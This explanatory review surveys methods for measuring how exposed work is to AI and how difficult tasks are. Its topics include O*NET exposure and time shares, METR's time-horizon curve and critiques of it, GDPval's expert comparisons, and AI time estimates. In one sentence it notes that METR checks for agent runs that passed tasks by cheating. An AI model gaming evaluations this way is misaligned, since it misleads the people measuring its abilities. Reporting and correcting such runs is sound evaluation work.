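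In the 2023 data, occupations that depend on programming and writing were more exposed, and those that depend on science and critical thinking were less exposed. Most people would call all four skills demanding, so exposure isn't simply the inverse of difficulty.

Some of the labels don't depend on what AI can do. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labelling negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits; counselling, where norms call for a human; and making reservations, which older software already handles. A task could move from E0 to E1 because customs changed, without becoming any easier for a person or a machine.

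Lee and colleagues studied actual use by comparing about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for AI agents and published on the code-sharing site GitHub with nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks. Among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, higher pay went with a closer match, but among those that need a master's degree or more, it went with a weaker one. The best-paid work may be too hard to specify in advance, or the professionals who do it may be free to decide how fast to hand it over. Only the first explanation would be a kind of difficulty, so the pattern can't be used to show that the best-paid work is harder for AI.

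### One description, many sizes

The most common task in Anthropic's usage data is modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6% of conversations on Claude.ai and 10% of the records from business customers in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026). This description covers both adding a missing bracket and tracking down a fault that appears once a week on one customer's server, which might take an experienced engineer a month.

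A single difficulty score for "debugging" averages over bugs as different as a bracket error and a server fault, so it can't explain why a model fixes the first and fails on the second. The average also changes with the mix of bugs people bring.

Many task descriptions also combine different kinds of work. For a tax preparer, the task of preparing simple to complex tax returns includes gathering documents, calculating taxable income, entering data and talking to the client. Dominski and colleagues had a language model split each O\*NET task into three to six subtasks and estimate each one's share of the time, which produced 99,157 subtasks. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga instead paired tasks with their detailed work activities. This separates repairing a heating system into diagnosis, which takes judgement but no physical work, and repair, which is mentally simpler but must be done on site.

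Splitting task descriptions helps when they mix different tasks, but it does little to separate small instances from large ones. "Calculate taxable income" can still apply to someone with one salary or someone with forty rental properties. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to look at instances, which an occupational database doesn't contain.

### How much of the day a task fills

Exposure studies usually report the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up. But ten small tasks may take less of the week than one large one. Eloundou and colleagues called it curious that barbers were rated fairly exposed. Barbers spend most of their day cutting hair, but booking and record-keeping also count as tasks.

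Researchers have tried several remedies, including weighting tasks by importance or frequency. Giving core tasks double the weight of supplemental ones is a very weak substitute for weighting by time. In estimates for nearly 18,000 tasks by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whether a task is core or supplemental explains only 1.3% of the variation in how long workers spend on it each day.

Two papers from 2026 estimate time directly. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, use only task frequency. They convert O\*NET's frequency categories into occurrences per year, so "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, and average these numbers across the workers surveyed. They then calculate a task's share of the job by dividing its occurrences by the total for all tasks in the occupation. On this measure, the top three tasks account for about 31% of the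 work in an average occupation.

That calculation treats every occurrence as equally long, so a phone call counts as much as a data analysis. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by recalculating the shares as if every non-routine task took twice as long as a routine one. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, but only 56% when the factor was five. They argue that durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. That limit seems too low, since a four-hour analysis takes eighty times as long as a three-minute call. The test also gives all non-routine tasks the same multiplier, so it can't detect errors caused by differences in length among them.

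Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate the missing durations. If f is how many times a day a worker does a task and w is how many hours one instance takes, then the durations in each occupation must satisfy

Σ f × w = 7,

where the sum runs over all the occupation's tasks and 7 is a working day minus breaks and unlisted activities. This isn't enough to find every w, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 compare the tasks in pairs and say which takes longer per instance. (Asking a model for the durations themselves had produced working days that were too long.) They turned the comparisons into a ranking, and then used linear programming to find durations that fit both the ranking and the seven hours.

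More than one solution can fit the constraints. Suppose a job has only two tasks, a short one done ten times a day and a longer one done once. The constraints imply only that the short task takes less than about 38 minutes. The researchers choose the solution with the widest gap between the longest and shortest tasks, which here would leave the short task with almost no time. Real occupations have more tasks and therefore more constraints, but the most distant alternative the researchers found still differed from their answer by an average of 1.5 hours, on a combined measure across all of an occupation's tasks. In 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution.

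The estimated ranking agrees fairly well with workers' own rankings. In each of five occupations, ten or eleven workers made the same comparisons, and their combined ranking correlated with the estimated one at 0.50 to 0.66, about as closely as individual workers agreed with the group. The hours given for each task have not been tested in a comparable way.

Reweighting by time changes some occupations dramatically:

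| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

AI can help a massage therapist with treatment plans and records, but not with the massage. Actuaries have many small tasks that involve dealing with people, but spend most of their time on a few large analytical ones. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop out of that group. Nine of the 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, and the replacements include economists, statisticians and judicial law clerks. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same.

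The two 2026 methods can give quite different results for the same job. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that ranking tasks by frequency alone correlated significantly with their ranking by time in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the correlation was on average negative. Some of this disagreement may come from their preference for wide gaps, which reduces the weight of short, frequent tasks. But long tasks tend to be rarer, so frequency shares probably understate the time spent on them.

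Neither kind of share measures difficulty. A task can take up a worker's day because each instance is long or because the worker repeats a trivial one hundreds of times. The time per instance, w, is closer to what researchers studying difficulty want, but it is still a single average over all instances of a task, such as every bug a programmer fixes.

### Effective coverage

Time shares can also be combined with evidence of how well AI performs. Appel and colleagues define effective AI coverage as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully:

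effective coverage = Σ (share of working time × success rate),

with nothing added for tasks that don't appear in the Claude.ai data. The time shares come from a model's estimates of hours and O\*NET's frequency ratings, and the success rates from Claude's own assessments of conversations.

Data entry workers have one of the highest scores, although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks (22%), because one of those two, reading source documents and entering the data, is most of the job. If that task took up 70% of the day and Claude succeeded 80% of the time (both numbers are invented), it would contribute 56 percentage points to the score by itself. Radiologists also move up, because Claude has high success rates on their two largest tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists move down because the half of their tasks that Claude covers doesn't include the laboratory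 research that takes the most time.

Effective coverage can't serve as a difficulty score either, even though it includes a success rate. Data entry and radiology both score high on it, although data entry needs little training and radiology needs many years of it.

The radiology result also needs some caution. Users choose what to bring to Claude, and Appel and colleagues warn that success rates will look too high if people avoid requests they expect to fail. A conversation matched to "interpreting images" might come from a student with a textbook case. Multiplying its success rate by a radiologist's working hours assumes that the hospital's cases are no harder than the ones in the conversations. The time shares are also uncertain, because the model-estimated shares from Anthropic's earlier work have a rank correlation of only 0.55 with those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

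### Separating thinking from handling and permission

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that exposure scores disagree because they squeeze several separate obstacles into one number. Their taxonomy keeps the 2023 question of what it would take for AI to halve the time a task takes, but answers it on three scales. The first two extend the old splits between routine and non-routine and between cognitive and manual work:

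| Level | Cognitive complexity (C) | Deployment difficulty (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Entirely digital |
| 1 | A manual could cover every step | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects |
| 2 | A manual can guide, but the worker must use judgement | Handling objects in a controlled setting |
| 3 | Only a specialist can do it | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting |
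| 4 | The worker creates methods or knowledge for others | Sensing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure |

The third scale covers regulation (R), with no barrier at R0, professional standards at R2, legal restrictions at R3, and tasks that need a human moral agent at R4. Sorting recycling is rated C1 and D3, while the legal brief is rated C3 and D0. A conventional exposure score would show only that the brief is more exposed.

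Three language models classified 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities. By their consensus, 40.2% of American working time, weighted by employment, goes to work that needs at most contextual judgement (C2), is entirely digital and faces no professional or legal barrier. Another 19.6% faces barriers from professional standards, legal restrictions or the need for a moral agent.

Of the scores built on O\*NET, the C scale probably comes closest to measuring difficulty for people, because it separates tasks anyone could do from those that require years of specialised experience. But it grades the kind of thinking rather than the amount, so checking one invoice against a list of rules and checking fifty thousand are both C1. The models also assign levels from the same short descriptions as before, so every instance of debugging still gets the same level.

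The 40.2% estimate depends on Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's decision to place the limit of AI's cognitive reach at C2. But they also report that the best models' scores on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from under 2% to 50% between November 2024 and March 2026, which they regard as consistent with C3. Moving the limit to C3 would add expert desk work that faces no regulatory barrier, so the estimate would rise even if the work stayed the same.

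## How is human completion time measured and turned into a capability score?

Timing people on each repair distinguishes fixing a missing bracket from spending a month tracking down a fault, whereas O\*NET uses a single description for all debugging. But timing is expensive because someone with the right skills has to do the whole task, preferably several times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known method for turning such times into a measure of AI capability. METR has since extended its task set twice, and most of the arguments about the method concern what happened as models caught up with the longest tasks.

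### Timing the people

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research-engineering problems, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, so that it could also measure older and much weaker models.

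One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data between two formats, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. Achieving a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies on past data takes eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

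METR measures how long the tasks take people by contracting professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they know the field but not the particular project. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The 2025 study used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

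A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful human attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert.

### Fitting the curve

METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents. In 2025 it ran each agent about eight times per task, and it now runs each one six times. Runs have limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. METR scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by cheating and correct the results.

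A logistic curve relates the success rate p to the task length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best explain each model's results, and gives tasks from large families of similar tasks less weight so that they don't dominate. The curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate:

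horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In an example with invented numbers, three people attempt a programming task. One finishes in one hour, another in four, and the third gives up after five. The geometric mean of the two successful times is √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes, so under METR's method this counts as a two-hour task. Two other tasks are rated at 30 minutes and eight hours. A model attempts each task ten times and succeeds eight times on the 30-minute task, five times on the two-hour task and twice on the eight-hour task. A curve with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly, since 1/(1 + 30/120) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 480/120) = 0.2. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and the 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon but a shallower slope of β = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only seven and a half minutes.

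Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dispute this assumption for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

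### What a horizon is not

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. It is most commonly misread as the length of time a model can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go, and an agent can also run for a long time on a task and then fail it.

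The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, including some that a model always completes and others that it always fails. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

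An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. In its January note, METR says some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could score no higher than 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

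A time horizon measured on software tasks also does not apply to other kinds of work. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software.

Even within software, an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to a professional's working day, because professionals rely on earlier conversations and on knowing the code. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

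### Whose time, and which attempts

When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the ratios between contractors and maintainers held in general, ten hours of a newcomer's work would take an insider between 33 minutes and two hours. A firm choosing between an AI model and a freelancer needs the newcomer's time. If it wants to know how much time AI would save its experienced staff, it needs to know how long the work takes them.

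Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 study, only 286 succeeded. METR ignores the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But an attempt abandoned after five hours is still evidence that the task can take longer than that. In the invented example above, counting the third person at five hours, the least that person could have needed, would raise the task's length from 120 minutes to 163. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

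The choice of average also affects the measured task length. METR says in its January note that using the arithmetic mean would make tasks with several successful attempts about 25% longer. In the example, the arithmetic mean would be 150 minutes. METR also acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

How people are paid could bias the measured times in either direction. People paid by the hour have little reason to hurry, even if they are told to. A bonus for speed gives them a reason to hurry, but it may also encourage them to abandon a task that is going badly. Because only successful attempts count, the average would then exclude those slow attempts and make the task look shorter than it is.

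Most of these choices affect the horizons far more than the trend. If a different way of timing people multiplied every task's length by k, every model's h would also be k times larger, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that depend on a task's length do more damage. Suppose that

measured time = c × (true time)^γ,

where c and γ are constants. The doubling time is then divided by γ. If long tasks were overstated more than short ones, with γ = 1.2, a true doubling time of six months would be measured as five.

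Something like this may have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those tasks, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the project would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate the time a contractor would need, most of all on the easier tasks. That would widen the range of task lengths at the short end, so the same improvement in a model would count as more doublings.

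ErnestScribbler tested several versions of the analysis on METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. One possible bias can't be tested without data that METR hasn't released. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and AI would be progressing faster than the chart shows.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

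According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. They were long enough to measure o3 but left little room to measure later models. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 very short ones, the same number as before. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, the new version added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with the new suite, most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

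But version 1.1 still had no task longer than 30 hours, and the uncertainty in the estimates grew quickly. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. METR researcher Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

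METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each sample. For Opus 4.6, the result depended on very few tasks. The suite had 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably. If a sample leaves out most of the tasks the model failed, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the fitted curve can place that point far beyond the length of the longest task. The upper end of the interval is therefore more than five times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it.

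The lengths of the long tasks were also the least certain. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 have an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement, and Cotra notes that such estimates are more common among long tasks. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR compared estimates with timed attempts on tasks that had both. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. So a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours, or 32.

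Errors of this size don't simply cancel out. The tasks at the top of a noisy list are partly the ones whose lengths somebody overestimated, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than they look. This would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and METR's note tries to work out by how much. It adds further random errors to the task lengths, observes how far the horizon rises, and projects the relationship backwards to a suite with no errors. The March note also tries other changes to the analysis:

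| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| No change | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Removing the model's few careless failures on very short tasks lowers its 50% horizon by three hours, even though its record on easy tasks improves. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly. The best fit to the real results is therefore a shallow curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the best fit is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

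A mistake in METR's own code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the code penalized steep slopes, which made recent models' curves too shallow and raised their 50% horizons. Correcting the mistake lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

METR also tried giving all the models the same slope, and this version best predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage on 11 of 12 measures. The reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

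The result for public tasks comes mostly from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and improved greatly on three others. This could mean the model had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this type. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

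The correction for errors in task lengths is the least certain number in the table. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

All of these estimates fall within the original interval, though the last only barely. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and reanalyzing the data can't make up for missing tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

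### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models that bear on how far AI could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended work, including tasks that depend on judgment, where models remain weaker.

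Estimating task lengths takes much less work than timing people. If half of all attempts fail, as in the 2025 study, getting two successful attempts at a 200-hour task would take around 800 hours of skilled work. That is almost a third of the human time spent on the entire original suite.

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) gives both figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper.

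If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, progress has been faster than most earlier forecasts implied. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

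The reliability of these numbers depends largely on the estimated task lengths. METR could check its earlier estimates only on tasks that someone had also been timed completing, and very few people will ever be timed on a task that takes weeks. If the new estimates are about as accurate as the old ones, a task estimated at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Random errors would partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were all twice the true length while its times for shorter tasks were right, the trend would include one doubling too many, or about 3.6 months of progress that never happened. The doubling time was the most robust result of the original method because timed tasks covered most of the range. It is more vulnerable to error now that the newest models' scores depend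 on estimated lengths.

Work that takes months may not count as a single task under METR's rule, which excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. If one person would need a month to build an online shop, a team could finish sooner by having one person work on the checkout while another builds the inventory page. Cotra suspects that most very large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". In the extreme case, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and a longer horizon would no longer indicate a harder kind of work.

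Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. By that measure, the online shop would take much less than a month, but a proof that takes one mathematician a year might still take most of a year, however many others joined in.

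## How reliable are difficulty ratings by experts and by AI models?

Most long tasks are never timed, so researchers have to estimate how long they take people. METR did this for many of its longest tasks, and studies of everyday AI use do it for almost all of theirs, because people who give a task to a chatbot don't also do it themselves for comparison. The estimates come from professionals who know the work or, increasingly, from AI models.

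### Four questions for a rater

| Question | Example | Does the answer depend on the AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is the task? | An accountant rates an audit 4 out of 5 | No |
| How long would it take a person? | A developer expects a repair to take three hours | No |
| Could AI do it or speed it up? | A labeller marks drafting a contract as exposed | Yes |
| Is this output good enough? | A lawyer prefers the AI's contract to a colleague's | Yes |

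Only the first two questions are about difficulty for people. The third is about the technology, like the question labellers answered using the exposure rubric, and the fourth is about one finished piece of work. A solicitor might find a simple will trivial to write and still reject an AI's draft because it names the wrong executor. So when a study reports that its experts agreed, it matters which question they were answering.

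### Developers' estimates and recorded times

Researchers can check a time estimate against the time a task actually takes, which they can't do with a score out of five. Software teams' records allow this check because developers often estimate how long a job will take and then log the hours. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses 1,000 such jobs from open-source projects. The developers' estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the recorded times, where 1 means that both rank the jobs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and recorded times was 0.67.

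A rank correlation of 0.50 means that a developer comparing two random jobs would pick the longer one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, if estimated and recorded times both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The correlation of the logarithms is higher than the rank correlation, probably because developers recognised the very short and very long jobs but had trouble ordering the ones in between.

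These developers knew the code, understood the background to each request and had seen how long similar jobs took. Their estimates may even look more accurate than they were, since someone who has promised to finish in four hours might cut the work short, or log four hours regardless of the time taken.

The time a task takes also depends on how familiar the person doing it is with the work. METR's maintainers finished repairs so much faster than its contractors that a maintainer's accurate estimate of their own time would be far too low for a newcomer. Raters therefore need to know whose time to estimate. Even then, experienced raters can still be wrong. Developers have misjudged how much time AI saved them on work they had just finished.

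### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best-known set of expert-written tasks is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on realistic office work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by their ratings, can be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges.

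People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. One task was to draw up a touring band's stage plan, with every microphone and monitor labelled. A general reviewer first checked that each task met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation then judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. A third reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks, for instance to flag any that seemed to take only five minutes.

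Experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 and estimated its completion time. In the full set, the middle half of the difficulty ratings lies between 3 and 4, while the middle half of the times ranges from two to eight hours. The longest task takes an estimated 605 hours. A five-point scale can only coarsely distinguish tasks that vary this much. The experts also rated tasks by the standards of their own occupation, so a concierge's 4 and a lawyer's 4 may not represent the same level of difficulty.

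GDPval also gives each task a dollar value by multiplying its estimated time by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The median task is worth about $147. Within an occupation, dollar value ranks tasks in the same order as estimated time. Between occupations, it gives more weight to an hour of better-paid work, so it adds information about pay but not about how hard a particular task is.

The experts reported the completion times themselves, and reviewers checked and sometimes corrected them. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published and used for its main results, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes in one analysis and 569 minutes (9.49 hours) in another. The two averages may be based on different people's reports.

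A gap of that size matters for estimates of the time AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets GPT-5 try a task once, reviews the result and does the whole task alone if the result isn't better than an expert's. The speedup is T / (c + (1 − p)T), the formula for AI that sometimes fails. With a completion time T of 404 minutes, a success rate p of 39% and a time c of about 113 minutes for the AI's work and the review, the speedup is 1.12. Raising T to 569 minutes increases the speedup to 1.24 and the estimated time saved from 11% to 19%, for the same AI and tasks. The review time, unlike the completion time, came from monitoring software.

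### What blind comparison measures

To grade the models, OpenAI showed experts from the relevant occupation the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human expert. The graders ranked the work and explained their choices, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. A model's score is usually the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The blinding was imperfect. For example, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

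Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how often two experts agreed by scoring a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0. Agreement was 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The average was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if two people picked winners by tossing a coin. When other experts re-rated comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of ratings. Experts with long careers in the same occupation evidently have quite different ideas of good work, but we can't infer from this whether they would also disagree about how hard the task was.

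Work that loses can still be usable. Raters most often judged GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. In the speedup calculation above, the professional redoes all of the losing work, which is often unnecessary.

Presentation also affects ratings. PDF, Excel and other files make up more than 80% of the outputs GDPval requires (The Decoder, *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, 2025), and this helped Claude Opus 4.1, which was much weaker on plain text. An accountant may reasonably prefer the better-looking of two correct spreadsheets, but that preference has little to do with how hard the accounts were to prepare.

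In GDPval's original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons with experts. In the updated results on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster *GDPval* (2026), the best model reached roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, but the best models now score well above that on this kind of work.

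Newer results mostly use a different scale. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the published tasks as GDPval-AA, which gives models Elo ratings from blind comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports version 2 of this test in its results table instead of the win rate against experts. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, closely followed by Meta's Muse Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scale is fixed by setting another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points means that it would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model, but the rating doesn't show how often it would beat a human expert.

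Version 2 had a human reference point. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a panel of three AI models judged the work, and experts' work corresponded to a rating of about 1000. If so, GPT-5.5, rated 1494, would beat the experts about 94% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 962, would do so about 45% of the time. In OpenAI's April table, the same models won or tied 84.9% and 67.3% of the time. Differences in the tools available and in how ties were counted may explain part of the difference, but GPT-5.5 does better on version 2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from better than the experts to slightly worse.

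### AI models as estimators of time

Studies of AI use cover too many conversations for people to rate. In the 2025 Anthropic study, Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would take people an average of 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude reduced that time by about 80%.

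Anthropic first tested whether Claude gave consistent answers. It reworded the question, for instance asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a competent human worker, and had Claude estimate the times for 1,800 conversations under each wording. The correlations on a logarithmic scale were between 0.89 and 0.93. This suggests that the wording has little effect, but the test would not detect a consistent error, such as always estimating that legal work takes twice as long as it does.

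A second test compared Claude with the software developers on the 1,000 recorded jobs:

| Estimator | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for ranking the jobs by length, but on a log scale, the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in job length and Claude's for only about 21% (the squared correlations). Giving Claude ten examples with their true times slightly improved its log-scale correlation but made its ranking worse.

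Claude saw only each job's title and description, so the comparison can't separate its skill at estimating from its lack of context. A developer who had never seen the code might have done no better.

Claude's estimates were also compressed: it overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones. This is partly to be expected from a sensible guesser with little information. If a ticket says only "login fails on some phones", the job might take ten minutes or three days, and a guess near the middle avoids the largest errors. Overall, Claude overestimated more often than it underestimated. Anthropic infers that the tasks people bring to Claude may be slightly shorter, and vary more in length, than it reports.

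It is unclear how far the results of this check apply to the usage study. For the software jobs, Claude had to give a number with no explanation. For the conversations, it could read the whole exchange and reason for a few sentences before estimating a time, and both differences probably improved its estimates. But because the check used software jobs, it can't establish whether Claude knows how long it takes to plan a lesson or review a lease. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4, and current models may well do better still.

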